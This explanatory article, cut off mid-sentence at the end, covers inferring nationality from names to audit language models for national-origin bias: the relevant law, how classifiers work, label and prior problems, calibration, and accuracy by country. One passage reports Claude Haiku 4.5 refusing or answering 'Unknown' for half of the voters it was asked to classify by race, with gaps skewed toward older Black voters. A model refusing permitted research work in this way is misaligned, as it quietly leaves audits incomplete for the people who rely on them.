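# Inferring nationality from names to audit language models for national-origin bias: how much error the proxy adds

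## What a name-based audit of national-origin bias measures

A name-based audit of national-origin bias tests whether a decision system treats people differently according to the country they or their ancestors come from, using names in place of missing records of nationality. The system might be a language model that ranks job applications, a lender's scoring model, or a filter that removes posts from a website. Auditors use names because they often have no other information about people's origins. A company's logs may list a name beside each decision but not the person's nationality or birthplace.

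Lending regulators in the United States had the same difficulty with race. Credit card and auto loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race, but the law generally forbids them to ask applicants their race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) describes how the federal consumer finance bureau instead estimated each borrower's race from surname and address, and used the estimates to support a $98 million fine against a major auto lender. Other researchers later found that the method appeared to overstate racial disparities. US fair-lending and fair-housing statutes also protect national origin, and an auditor of national origin has many more groups to tell apart.

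A proxy is a feature that an auditor uses in place of an unrecorded trait. Here, the trait is nationality and the proxy is the person's name. A program called a classifier takes the name and returns a likely country. That country is the person's assigned nationality, which may differ from their true nationality.

### Nationality and national origin

Nationality means the country a person is a citizen of or, in a dataset, the country label that the dataset gives that person. National origin is a legal term for coming from, or having ancestors from, a particular country. For many people the two coincide. They do not for Andrey Kim, an invented software engineer:

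| Trait | Andrey Kim |
|---|---|
| Citizenship | Russia |
| Country of birth | Uzbekistan |
| Ancestry | Korea |
| Ethnicity | Koryo-saram, the Korean minority of the former Soviet Union |
| Country of residence | Germany |

A name is decent evidence for some of these rows and almost no evidence for others. Parents pass on surnames and choose given names, so names tend to follow ancestry and language. Kim's surname points to Korea and his given name to the Russian-speaking world. Nothing in his name points to Germany, and becoming a German citizen would not change it. Neighbouring countries also share whole names. *NameBERT* (Ming, Shi and Hu, 2026) gives the example of "Andrey Ivanov", which occurs in both Ukraine and Russia.

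The labels that classifiers learn from can also confuse nationality with place of work. Ming and colleagues trained their classifier on 1.34 million names of academic authors and took each author's "nationality" from the country at the end of the author's institutional address. An Andrey Kim at a university in Munich would be labeled German. The researchers acknowledge that affiliation and nationality can differ, and they dropped authors who listed institutions in several countries, but someone who has only published from one foreign country keeps that country's label. An auditor who reads that a classifier is 70% accurate on nationality therefore still has to find out which row of the table that figure applies to.

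### What the law protects

US law treats national origin and citizenship separately. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, protects national origin but not citizenship as such. The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing, but it protects only citizens and certain noncitizens, including refugees and many permanent residents. The leading case on what Title VII covers is *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973), in which a company with a policy against hiring noncitizens rejected Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in San Antonio. The U.S. Supreme Court defined national origin as the country where a person was born or, more broadly, the country their ancestors came from, and held that refusing to hire a noncitizen is not in itself national-origin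 discrimination. Under that definition, Kim's national origin is Uzbekistan or Korea, so an auditor relying on citizenship records, even perfect ones, would incorrectly classify his national origin as Russia for the purposes of Title VII.

*Espinoza* also shows how a comparison of names can completely miss a rule against hiring noncitizens. Farah refused to hire any noncitizens, but people of Mexican ancestry made up more than 96% of the employees at its San Antonio division, and the worker it hired in Espinoza's place was a citizen with a Spanish surname. An auditor who sorted applicants by surname would probably have found no bias against Mexican names.

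The line between citizenship and origin is less clean than the holding suggests. Justice Douglas objected in dissent that people become aliens in only one way, by being born abroad, so a ban on aliens is in practice a preference for the native-born. A law blog has since found a route to a similar conclusion. Dorf on Law's *Is Anti-American Bias a Type of National-Origin Discrimination?* (2025) points out that the Supreme Court's later decision in *Bostock* asks whether the outcome would have been different but for the protected trait. With birthright citizenship, a foreigner whom an employer rejects for lacking citizenship would usually have had it if born in the United States. That remains an argument and not a ruling. The regulations do already forbid citizenship requirements that have the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin, according to the EEOC's *Scope of title VII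 protection* (2014). (The EEOC, or Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, is the federal agency that enforces Title VII.)

The EEOC counts *perceived* national origin, which matters for audits because anyone who reacts to a name is reacting to a guess about origin. Its *Guidelines on Discrimination Because of National Origin*, still in effect in September 2026, cover people who have the physical, cultural or linguistic characteristics of a national origin group, and they list a name associated with such a group among the grounds that the agency examines. The agency's public guidance, *National Origin Discrimination*, covers workers who appear to be of a certain ethnic background "even if they are not".

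Most, but not all, courts have agreed. In *EEOC v. WC&M Enterprises Inc* (2007), colleagues had called a car salesman from India "Taliban" and "Arab". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit let the claim proceed and held that the harassers did not need to have identified his country correctly. In *Myrtil v. Serra Chevrolet*, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee reached the same view about a salesman of Haitian family whose manager kept calling him "Jamaica". The judge also cited contrary decisions from district courts in Tennessee, Ohio and Kansas, among others. Those courts reasoned that Title VII lacks the word "perceived", and that Congress had shown in disability law that it knew how to protect people wrongly taken for members of a group. The magistrate judge found no ruling on the point from the appeals court that covers Tennessee,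 so the question is open in at least part of the country.

The law firm Ogletree Deakins' *Workplace Language Rules and the EEOC's Renewed Focus* reports that the EEOC adopted a plan in June 2026 to move away from disparate-impact cases, which concern neutral practices that fall harder on one group. Days later, the Justice Department called the agency's existing guidelines on such cases unconstitutional. Fourteen states have said they will keep enforcing their own disparate-impact laws. An audit that only shows unequal average outcomes is evidence of disparate impact, so federal agencies are now less receptive to it than those states are. The EEOC has also made bias against Americans a priority, but names are poorly suited to detecting that bias because a US citizen by birth can have a name from anywhere.

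European Union law defines the categories differently. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits discrimination by racial or ethnic origin but does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, as training slides from ERA, the Academy of European Law, set out. The EU treaties separately prohibit nationality discrimination, chiefly to protect citizens of member states. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025) summarises a December 2025 ruling on a Danish housing law that singles out neighbourhoods where "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" make up more than half the residents. The Court held that ethnic origin rests on several factors, such as nationality, religion, language, culture and background, and that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough on its own to place a person in an ethnic group.

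That is a partial setback for an audit whose only variable is an assigned country. But the Court added that a category can cover several ethnic origins and still have a direct link to ethnicity, and it left the Danish court to decide whether the Western/non-Western distinction does. According to *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing*, the Court's Advocate General had gone further and considered the distinction plainly ethnic, even though it spans more than a hundred nationalities. A gap between groups of countries might therefore support a claim of ethnic discrimination in the EU if other evidence connects the grouping to ethnicity.

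The Danish judgment offers no guidance on mistaken perception. The closest authority is probably the older *Feryn* case, excerpted in slides from ERA (2025). A company director had announced that the firm could not employ "immigrants" as fitters because customers did not want them in their homes. The Court held that public statements ruling out employees of a certain ethnic or racial origin suffice for a presumption of direct discrimination. The presumption arose from the employer's stated category, without proof of any particular applicant's ancestry, but the Court did not hold that acting on a mistaken guess about someone's origin counts as discrimination.

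### Records audits and name-substitution tests

Auditors use names in two quite different designs. A records audit starts from decisions about real people. The auditor runs each name through a classifier, groups the people by assigned nationality, averages the outcome in each group and subtracts one average from another. Because each name belongs to a real person with a true nationality, the classifier's assignment is either right or wrong.

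In a name-substitution test, the experimenter writes an input, changes only the name, and compares the model's outputs. The name is the treatment, like the drug in a clinical trial, and the test doesn't need real people. *Obscured but Not Erased* (Pelosio, Batra and colleagues, 2025) built such a test from an existing set of questions about stereotypes. One original question describes two homes for sale, one owned by an Indian family and one by an Iraqi family, and asks which is hard to sell because it smells. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The researchers replaced the nationalities with first names throughout the set, so these homes became Santhosh's family's and Hussein's family's. They aimed for ten names for each of 68 nationalities, half male and half female.

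When names replaced nationalities, GPT-4o's error rate on questions with no determinable answer fell to 68% of its original level, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's fell to 76%. The models may stereotype less when they see a name than when they see the word "Iraqi", or they may not have associated some names with the intended country. Pelosio and colleagues note that "Mohammed" is now among the most registered names in the United Kingdom. The drop in errors alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

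Proxy error means something different in each design. In a records audit, it means misclassifying a real person, for example by counting a Ukrainian as Russian. In a name-substitution test, it means using a name that fails to signal the intended country, or that also signals something else, such as religion or class. A substitution test changes only the name, so it can show that the name caused a difference in output, which comes close to what US law calls disparate treatment. It does not estimate how the system's actual decisions affect actual nationals of a country. A records audit is meant to estimate this, but real applicants also differ in experience, education and much else, so even a perfectly measured difference does not establish that nationality caused it.

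### Measuring the error and the gap

An invented records audit of 100 job applicants, 80 of them Russian citizens and 20 Ukrainian, is enough to define the quantities. A language model has shortlisted some of them. The auditor has the names and a classifier that chooses between the two countries. The resulting confusion matrix, a table of how many people of each true nationality receive each assigned nationality, looks like this:

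| | Assigned Russia | Assigned Ukraine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly Russian** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Truly Ukrainian** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Recall is the share of a country's nationals whom the classifier assigns to that country. It is calculated along a row, and is 70/80, or 87.5%, for Russia and 15/20, or 75%, for Ukraine. Precision is the share of the people assigned to a country who are its nationals. It is calculated down a column, and is 70/75, or about 93%, for Russia but only 15/25, or 60%, for Ukraine. The other 40% of the people assigned to Ukraine are Russian, because there were so many more Russians to misclassify. Records auditors work with the columns because they see only assigned nationality.

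The gap is the difference in average outcome between two nationality groups. Chen and colleagues write it as

δ = E(Y | A = a) − E(Y | A = b),

where Y is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise, A is the true group, and E(Y | A = a) is the average of Y among members of group a. Suppose the model shortlisted 48 of the 80 Russians (60%) and 8 of the 20 Ukrainians (40%). The true gap is 20 percentage points.

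Suppose next that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to who was shortlisted. Then 6 of the 10 misclassified Russians and 2 of the 5 misclassified Ukrainians are on the shortlist. The "Russian" column has 42 + 2 = 44 shortlisted out of 75, or 58.7%, and the "Ukrainian" column has 6 + 6 = 12 out of 25, or 48%. The auditor reports a gap of 10.7 points, about half the true gap.

But the confusion matrix shows only how many people the classifier misplaces, not which ones. With the same matrix and a true gap of 20 points, the measured gap is 58.7 points if all 10 misplaced Russians missed the shortlist and all 5 misplaced Ukrainians made it. If the misplaced Russians were all shortlisted and the misplaced Ukrainians all rejected, the measured gap is −21.3 points, and the auditor concludes that the model favours Ukrainians. Those are the extremes, and real errors will rarely match outcomes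 so closely. The central question for any audit of this kind is how far the measured gap can be from the true one, and what an auditor who sees only the columns can find out about that difference.

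## How a classifier assigns a country to a name

A name classifier turns a name into numbers, computes a score for each country on its list, and returns the country with the highest score. Its designers set the weights used to compute the scores by training it on names that already have country labels. An auditor needs to know how the classifier computes scores and where its training labels came from to predict which people it will assign to the wrong country.

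### One name, step by step

A simple classifier that covers only four countries might receive the name of Andrey Kim, the invented engineer with Russian citizenship and Korean ancestry. The classifier first cuts the name into n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring characters. "Kim" contains the letters k, i and m, the two-letter runs "ki" and "im", and the three-letter run "kim". "Andrey" contains "and", "ndr", "dre" and so on. The classifier records these in a list of numbers, called features, with one position for every n-gram in the training data. The list can have tens of thousands of positions, nearly all of them zero for any one name.

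Each country then gets a score:

z_c = b_c + w_c1·x_1 + w_c2·x_2 + …

Here x_j is the value of feature j, w_cj is how strongly that n-gram counts for or against country c, and b_c is country c's starting score, which does not depend on the name. After training, "kim" would have a large positive weight for South Korea, and "drey" for Russia and Ukraine.

Scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

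p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

With invented scores for Andrey Kim, the result looks like this:

| Country | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2.0 | 7.39 | 51% |
| Russia | 1.5 | 4.48 | 31% |
| Ukraine | 0.5 | 1.65 | 11% |
| Germany | 0.0 | 1.00 | 7% |

In the last step, the classifier picks the country with the largest probability, so it labels Kim South Korean. That matches his ancestry but not his citizenship, and the label is the same whether South Korea's probability was 51% or 99%. *NLP From Scratch* (Robertson, 2017), a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, contains an extreme case. It runs the name "Albert" through an untrained network that chooses among 18 languages rather than countries. The languages all get roughly equal probabilities, as they should, but the program still outputs "Czech", which has about 6% when an even split would give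 each language 5.6%.

Training sets the weights by means of a penalty called cross-entropy loss. For one name with the label y, it is

L = −log p_y,

which is close to zero when the classifier gives the labeled country a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The training program averages the loss over many names, nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. If Kim's label is Russia, his loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.18. If his label is Germany, because that is where he works, the loss is 2.68. The nudge then raises Germany's score and lowers the other three, South Korea's most of all. One such record changes very little. With thousands of them, "kim" becomes mild evidence for Germany. That is correct if the auditor wants to know where people work, and an error if the auditor wants to know where they come from.

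### What the architecture changes

Nearly all trained name-nationality classifiers output a probability for each country. They differ mainly in how they turn the name into numbers.

The classifier above is linear, so it adds up the evidence from each n-gram separately. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) built a linear support vector machine from n-grams of one to four characters, with extra weight for n-grams that few names contain. A support vector machine maximises the margin between classes instead of minimising cross-entropy, so its raw scores are not probabilities, and Inoshita had to fit a curve to convert them. Linear models handle combinations poorly because, for example, "Kim" adds the same amount to South Korea's score after "Andrey" as after "Min-jun".

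A recurrent network can make the effect of "Kim" depend on what came before it. It processes the characters in order and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step:

h_t = σ(W·x_t + U·h_(t−1) + b)

The new state h_t depends on the current character x_t and the previous state. W, U and b are learned weights, and σ is a function that maps the result into a fixed range. The final state goes to the softmax. In simple versions, the final state tends to retain little information about early characters, so Lee, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Name Nationality Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a variant called an LSTM, whose learned gates control what the state keeps. They ran three LSTMs side by side, on single characters, pairs and triples, and joined the results. For Georg Tallberg, a Finn, their network ranked Finland fifth, after Sweden, Norway, Azerbaijan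 and Germany. Two older feature-based methods left Finland out of their top five, apparently because they relied too heavily on the German-looking "-berg".

*Nationality Prediction from Name*, by Park, describes Name2Nat, a free software package that uses a similar network but runs it over the name in both directions. For "Jing Xu" it gives probabilities of 86% for Chinese, 10% for Taiwanese and 2% for American. When a name appears in Wikipedia, the package returns the nationality from that page with a probability of exactly 1. This can mislead auditors, because a job applicant named Angela Merkel would be labeled German with that same probability, whatever her actual nationality.

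NamePrism works with whole first names and surnames. Ye, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Nationality Classification Using Name Embeddings*, started from 57 million email contact lists. People tend to write to others of their own background, so names that often share a contact list probably share an origin. The researchers gave each name a position in a 100-dimensional space, called an embedding, so that such names lie close together. The classifier then applies Bayes' rule:

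P(N | first, last) ∝ P(first | N) · P(last | N) · P(N)

N is the nationality group, and the sign ∝ means "proportional to". The first two terms are the share of group N with that first name and the share with that surname. NamePrism calculates these shares directly from its labeled data when a name is common enough there. For a rarer name, it estimates them from the name's nearest neighbors in the embedding space. If that fails, it uses the name's first or last few letters or, as a last resort, its alphabet.

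Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of Russians have the first name Andrey and 0.1% have the surname Kim, while the shares in South Korea are 0.001% and 20%. A classifier that multiplies the two shares gets a product ten times larger for Russia, so it would correctly assign Andrey Kim, a Russian citizen, to Russia.

The classifier would do worse with a minority that keeps both its own first names and its own surnames, because its formula assumes that first names and surnames are independent within a nationality. Suppose such a minority makes up 2% of a country and nobody else there uses its names. About 2% of the country then has both a first name and a surname from that minority, but the formula multiplies 2% by 2% and gets 0.04%, which is fifty times too low. The classifier therefore underestimates the chance that a person with such a name belongs to the country, and will tend to assign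 them to their ancestors' country instead.

NameBERT starts from a transformer that had already been trained on ordinary writing in many languages. A transformer is a type of network that can relate every part of a text to every other part. NameBERT breaks a name into subwords, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A common name may stay whole, while a rare one splits into several subwords. The network condenses these into a single vector, and a final layer turns the vector into 99 country scores. Ming and colleagues then trained the whole system further on names, with the same cross-entropy loss.

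Pre-trained transformers did slightly worse than the linear model in Inoshita's comparison, which may be due to the size of the training set, about 60,000 names for 99 countries. Inoshita suggests another reason, that a subword vocabulary built for ordinary text may split a suffix that indicates the country. This may be a weaker explanation, because one of the transformers reads single characters and scored about the same as the one that uses subwords.

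### Asking a language model

A large language model can assign a country to a name without being trained on labeled names. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, argues that their training text already places full names next to ethnic, religious and national descriptions. Inoshita's basic prompt listed 99 nationalities, and GPT-4.1-mini returned its five best guesses in order of confidence. It was far more accurate than any trained classifier in the comparison. Asking it to choose a continent first, then a region, then a country made it less accurate, probably because an early mistake rules out the right answer. NamePrism also works from broad groups to narrow ones, so it carries the same risk.

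*Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026) did better still with an indirect question. Two prompts each ask the model to recall up to four real, famous people with the same or a very similar name, one covering figures such as politicians and scientists and the other covering sport and entertainment. The program then counts the nationalities of the people recalled and assigns the most frequent one to the name. However, the test names came from Wikipedia, so the model could sometimes recall the person whose nationality it was meant to infer. Most job applicants in an audit are not famous, so the method may lose much of its advantage on their names.

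Language models can also decline to answer. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked three models to classify North Carolina voters by race. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable label for only half of the voters, refusing outright for 21% and answering "Unknown" for 29%. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 91%. Haiku's "Unknown" answers were disproportionately for older Black voters. Models may refuse less often when asked about nationality than about race, and Inoshita's prompts almost always produced a listed country. But if an auditor drops the unlabeled names without reporting it, the audit no longer covers everyone it appears to cover.

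Small classifiers are still cheaper and faster for large audits. Ming and colleagues found that GPT-5 processed about four names per second at $469 per million names, while NameBERT processed 1,831 names per second on a laptop's graphics card.

### What the training data call nationality

Each training set has its own definition of nationality. The table shows the label Andrey Kim would probably get in four of them if he had been an Olympic athlete, had a Wikipedia page, used Twitter or published research from Munich.

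| Source of labels | What the label records | Probable label for Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic records (Lee and colleagues' network) | Country in the athlete's record | Russia |
| Wikipedia (Name2Nat) | Most frequent nationality word in the page's categories | Russian |
| Email and Twitter (NamePrism) | Country attached to the name; on Twitter, the user's stated location | German |
| Academic papers (NameBERT) | Country of the author's institution | Germany |

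None of these is a citizenship record. The Olympic data come fairly close, but some of their country labels are out of date. The most frequent label among Lee and colleagues' 17,721 athletes is the USSR, and the Federal Republic of Germany is listed separately from Germany.

Park extracted Name2Nat's labels from Wikipedia's categories, which reflect what volunteer editors consider worth recording. The labels are inconsistent. English, Welsh and British are separate nationalities, and Basque, Catalan, Tamil and Tibetan also count as nationalities, but there is no Spanish, Swedish or Polish label. Name2Nat therefore has to give a Spanish applicant some other label, such as Mexican, Argentine or Catalan. Small countries have labels but very few training names. Of the 890,248 names, Laos has 26, Kyrgyzstan 16, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines 8.

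Most of NamePrism's 74 million labeled names come from email. About 6 million come from Twitter, where Ye and colleagues collected followers of regional celebrities, took what they had typed in the "location" field, and used Google Maps to match the more popular entries to countries. A migrant who typed "Berlin" therefore counts as German. The researchers sorted 118 countries into 39 groups by cultural, ethnic and linguistic similarity. One group, "Jewish", does not correspond to a country, and Spanish-speaking countries share a group because their names are too alike to separate.

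They also left out the United States, Canada and Australia because these are countries of immigration. The classifier therefore can't label an American citizen called Kim as American, and will probably label them Korean. That is wrong as a measure of citizenship. But national origin under US law includes ancestry, so "Korean" may be closer than "American" to what an auditor applying that law needs.

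### Migrants in the academic data

NameBERT's labels have the opposite bias, because they record the country where an author works. The share of researchers who come from abroad varies widely by country and field. *Foreign Born Scientists*, a 2011 survey of 17,182 researchers in 16 countries, found that immigrants made up 56.7% of the scientists working in Switzerland but only 0.8% of those in India, so a Swiss label is much weaker evidence of origin than an Indian one. In economics and econometrics, 68% of academic staff at British universities were not UK nationals, according to HESA's *Higher Education Staff Data 2021/22*.

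*Analysing Scientific Mobility and Collaboration in the Middle East and North Africa* (2020) uses a stricter rule than dropping authors with institutions in several countries. It accepts a single country of origin only if the country of an author's first publication is also the one that appears most often in their later work. Someone who emigrated in mid-career would then usually count as having no clear origin, instead of getting the wrong one. People who left home to do a doctorate would still be assigned the wrong country.

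Ming and colleagues tested their labels by using GPT-4o to check whether each of a sample of names was reasonably common in its labeled country. Overall, 84% of the names passed, ranging from about 95% for East Asian countries to about 60% for African ones. These figures measure how plausible a name is for its labeled country, not how often the label matches the person's nationality. A British researcher called John Smith at an American university would pass the check if he were mislabeled as American, while a French citizen with a Vietnamese name could fail it even if correctly labeled as French.

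The standard also varied by country. GPT-4o had to find a name clearly characteristic of a country with distinctive naming customs, but only plausible for a multicultural one. The low African figure might reflect foreign researchers at African institutions, GPT-4o's limited knowledge of African names, or the way the two standards were applied. The check can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would be an error in the labels.

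The researchers also trained a second version of NameBERT with extra data. They asked GPT-5 to invent realistic names for 57 countries that had few real examples. In those records, "nationality" means the country that GPT-5 associates with an invented name, not the nationality of a real person.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) includes a rule-based classifier for Chinese names and describes its labels as only a noisy sign of a possible cultural or linguistic connection, explicitly not a measure of nationality or citizenship. That is a reasonable description of most classifiers in this field, including those whose papers have "nationality" in the title.

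### How the training mix becomes a prior

Many names occur in several countries, and for these the classifier's answer depends on how many names each country contributed to the training data. "Y. Wang" appears under 14 countries in the academic data, and 56.5% of its entries are from China. NameBERT predicts China with a probability of 0.553. The close match follows from the loss function. If a share s_c of a name's entries comes from country c, the average loss on that name is

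−Σ_c s_c · log p_c,

and this is smallest when every p_c equals s_c. Training therefore pulls the probabilities towards the shares in the training data.

Ming and colleagues consider this behaviour appropriate for studying whole populations, but that holds only if the auditor keeps the probability for each country. An auditor who keeps only the most probable country counts every Y. Wang as Chinese, including the 43.5% with other labels.

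The same thing happens on a larger scale with race in the United States. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, estimated the racial make-up of Florida's voters from names and addresses. Assigning each voter their most likely race overestimated the white share by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities underestimated it by 1.4 points.

In Bayes' rule, the prior, P(N), is the probability of each nationality before the classifier processes the name. The prior comes from the classifier's training data, and training sets can differ widely. Americans make up 27% of Name2Nat's training names, about 25 times the Chinese share. Inoshita took his data from the same collection but kept at most 800 names per nationality, which cut the American share to about 1%. If a name were equally common among people labeled American and people labeled British, and absent elsewhere, a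 classifier that had learned Name2Nat's proportions exactly would assign it an 84% probability of being American. With Inoshita's cap, the same name would get 50%.

Adding invented names to the training data also shifts the prior. Bhutan and North Korea each have fewer than 50 real entries in the academic data, and the plan was for GPT-5 to generate about 3,000 training names for a typical rare country. The version of NameBERT trained with these additions did slightly worse overall on Wikipedia names, and Ming and colleagues suspect that the changed mix of countries is the cause.

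An auditor can replace the prior after training. NamePrism makes this easy because P(N) is a separate term in its formula. Ye and colleagues had about ten times as many British names as South African ones, although the two countries have similar populations, so they built a version that uses world population figures instead. For a network whose prior is buried in its weights, the equivalent correction is

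new p_c ∝ p_c · (country c's share of the audited group) / (its share of the training data).

Suppose Chinese nationals are a quarter as common, relative to everyone else, among a company's applicants as in the academic data. The probability that Y. Wang is Chinese then falls from 55% to about 24%. The correction assumes that a country's nationals among the applicants have the same mix of names as its entries in the training data. That assumption is doubtful for migrants, who often come from particular regions or minorities. The correction also requires the auditor to know roughly how many applicants come from each country, which is part of what the auditor was using the names to estimate.

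Ignoring the prior is worse. Chasalow and colleagues trained a model to recognise surnames similar to those on a language model's list of "Asian" surnames. The list included "Lee", so "Lee" and similar names got high scores, although most people called Lee on Florida's voter roll are white or Black. The score measured how much a name looks like the names on the list, without adjusting for how few Floridians are Asian.

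### When a probability can be taken at face value

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the names that it assigns to a country with a probability of 70%, 70% should belong to that country. The usual definition, which *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) restates, is

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

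where Ŷ is the assigned class, Y is the true one, and P̂ is the probability that the classifier gave to Ŷ. Calibration differs from accuracy. A useless classifier that ignored the name and gave everyone the same probabilities, equal to each country's share of the group, would be perfectly calibrated. Calibration matters to auditors because some ways of estimating a gap use the probabilities directly.

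Neural networks are often overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularised a simple repair called temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number T before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

The analyst chooses T using labeled names that the classifier did not train on. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities. With T = 2, the probabilities for Andrey Kim become 38% for South Korea, 30% for Russia, 18% for Ukraine and 14% for Germany, so South Korea still ranks first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that changing T never changes the ranking, so it can't correct a wrongly assigned nationality.

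A value of T that works well for one group of people also may not suit another. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration error rose for every image classifier it tested when the images differed from the training data, even after temperature scaling. Name audits involve the same kind of change. For example, a classifier trained on academics' names may be used on warehouse applicants, who come from a different mix of countries and are less likely to be listed with only a first initial, as in "Y. Wang". About one in eight US-affiliated authors in NameBERT's data is listed that way.

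Many prompts make a language model return a ranked list without probabilities, which leaves no calibration to check. Dasanaike avoided this problem by training a small classifier on labels from a language model. The classifier's probabilities were well calibrated in his tests on ethnicity.

Calibration is also relative to a particular label. NameBERT's 0.553 probability of China for "Y. Wang" is almost perfectly calibrated to the country of an author's institution. That label assigns a Chinese citizen at an American university to the United States, so the share of Y. Wangs who are Chinese citizens could be well above 55%, and the share with Chinese ancestry is probably higher still. Temperature scaling on more names from the same source would not correct this discrepancy. To detect it, an auditor needs people whose nationality is known from a source other than their institution's address.

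## How accurate the classifiers are, country by country

Name2Nat, a free package trained on Wikipedia names, assigns the right country to 96% of names in one test and 24% in another. Most of the difference comes from the tests, because accuracy depends on whose names are used, how many come from each country, and whether they were in the classifier's training data. An auditor can't work out from an overall accuracy figure how many Belarusians a classifier will miss.

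### Ninety-nine nationalities on Wikipedia

Inoshita tested six trained classifiers and six ways of prompting GPT-4.1-mini on the same 7,534 names from Wikipedia. There were roughly 50 to 80 names for each of the 99 nationalities, so random guessing would be right about 1% of the time. The last row of the table comes from Inoshita's later method, which asks the model to recall famous people with similar names.

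| Method | Right country | Right country among top five |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine on n-grams | 48.1% | 71.0% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer | 44.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, asked directly | 75.9% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, asked to review its own answer | 77.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, recalling famous namesakes | 81.7% | 90.2% |

More elaborate prompts did not reliably help. Asking GPT-4.1-mini to analyse the name step by step lowered its accuracy to 70.9%, and showing it 14 worked examples lowered it to 73.0%.

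Inoshita also compared the 33 nationalities with the most training names to the 33 with the fewest. GPT-4.1-mini scored 79.4% on the first group and 72.5% on the second. XLM-RoBERTa fell further, from 48.1% to 37.2%, while the linear model scored 47% on both. Inoshita had dropped every nationality with fewer than 500 names and capped the others at 800, so the test excludes nationalities that are scarce in the data, such as Laotian and Kyrgyz.

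### Which countries get mixed up

The most frequent errors mostly run between countries that share a language or a history. No nationality has more than 80 test names, which sets a minimum for the share of each group that a classifier got wrong in a particular way:

| True label | Assigned label | Classifier | Names | Share of the true group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | British | GPT-4.1-mini | 67 | at least 84% |
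| Tamil | Indian | GPT-4.1-mini | 60 | at least 75% |
| Uruguayan | Argentine | GPT-4.1-mini | 29 | at least 36% |
| Belarusian | Russian | both | 25 each | at least 31% |
| Jamaican | American | GPT-4.1-mini | 24 | at least 30% |
| Brazilian | Portuguese | XLM-RoBERTa | 21 | at least 26% |
| Peruvian | Mexican | XLM-RoBERTa | 20 | at least 25% |

The first two rows are hardly errors, because English people are British and many Tamils are Indian. Counting those two and "Welsh as British" as correct would raise GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by about two points, to 78%. The Belarusian and Uruguayan rows matter more to an auditor because they assign people from a smaller country to a larger neighbour, and the reverse error is not among either classifier's ten most frequent. Germany and Austria are an exception, because XLM-RoBERTa labeled 20 Germans as Austrian and 20 Austrians as German.

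Inoshita says XLM-RoBERTa often labels Peruvians, Ecuadorians and Colombians as Mexican because its training data contains so many Mexican names. That can't be the whole explanation, because with the cap in place, Mexico had at most 1.6 times as many names as any other country on the list.

### Near misses and broader groups

Labeling a Belarusian as Russian does no harm in an audit that compares Eastern Europe with South Asia. Inoshita argues that language models have an advantage here because their errors tend to be "near misses", but the 86.2% regional accuracy reported for names with the wrong country is really the figure for all names, including those with the right country. GPT-4.1-mini got the country wrong for 1,831 names and still got the region right for 788 of them, or 43%. XLM-RoBERTa did so for 1,743 of 4,242, or 41%, and a difference that small could easily be chance. For the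 seven methods in Inoshita's later paper, the share ranges from 38% to 43%.

The language model makes fewer errors than XLM-RoBERTa, but its wrong guesses are not noticeably closer to the correct country. It still has a large advantage for an auditor who works with regions, because it put 14% of all names in the wrong region, compared with 33% for XLM-RoBERTa.

An auditor who needs regions should ask the model for a country and do the grouping separately. Grouping GPT-4.1-mini's country answers gives 86.2% accuracy. When Inoshita asked it to choose directly among 14 regions, it was right only 71.5% of the time, which is worse than the 76% it scored on 99 countries. Inoshita suggests that the model had little room left to improve, but that can't explain the drop, because a correct country also gives the correct region. More likely, the model drew regional borders differently from the study,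 whose "Northern Europe" contains a single nationality and whose map puts Mexico and Cuba in different regions. Even with only six continents to choose from, the best of the six prompts scored 85.4%, still slightly below the result from grouping countries.

Ming and colleagues tested how grouping countries affects accuracy on academics' names. GPT-5 was right for 58.6% of names with 99 countries, 75.3% with NamePrism's 39 groups, and 79.1% with 12 groups. They conclude that the low score on 99 countries comes mainly from confusion among closely related countries, not from bad labels. But GPT-5 still got 20.9% of names wrong with 12 groups, about half of the 41.4% it got wrong with 99 countries. Confusion between closely related countries, such as Ukraine and Russia, can therefore explain only about half of the errors.

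Broad groups can also hide bias in ways that accuracy figures don't show. *'Moving On'* (2022), a study of inventors' ethnic origins, merges NamePrism's groups into a shorter list that puts Pakistani and Bangladeshi names under "Arabic" and Romanian names under "Italian". Labeling a Romanian as Italian then counts as correct, but an audit using this list can't detect bias against Romanians unless the bias also affects Italians.

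### Why 70% accuracy can hide a failure on small countries

On academics' names, NameBERT is right 69.9% of the time across 99 countries, but its macro-F1 is only 0.349. The F1 score for one country combines precision and recall:
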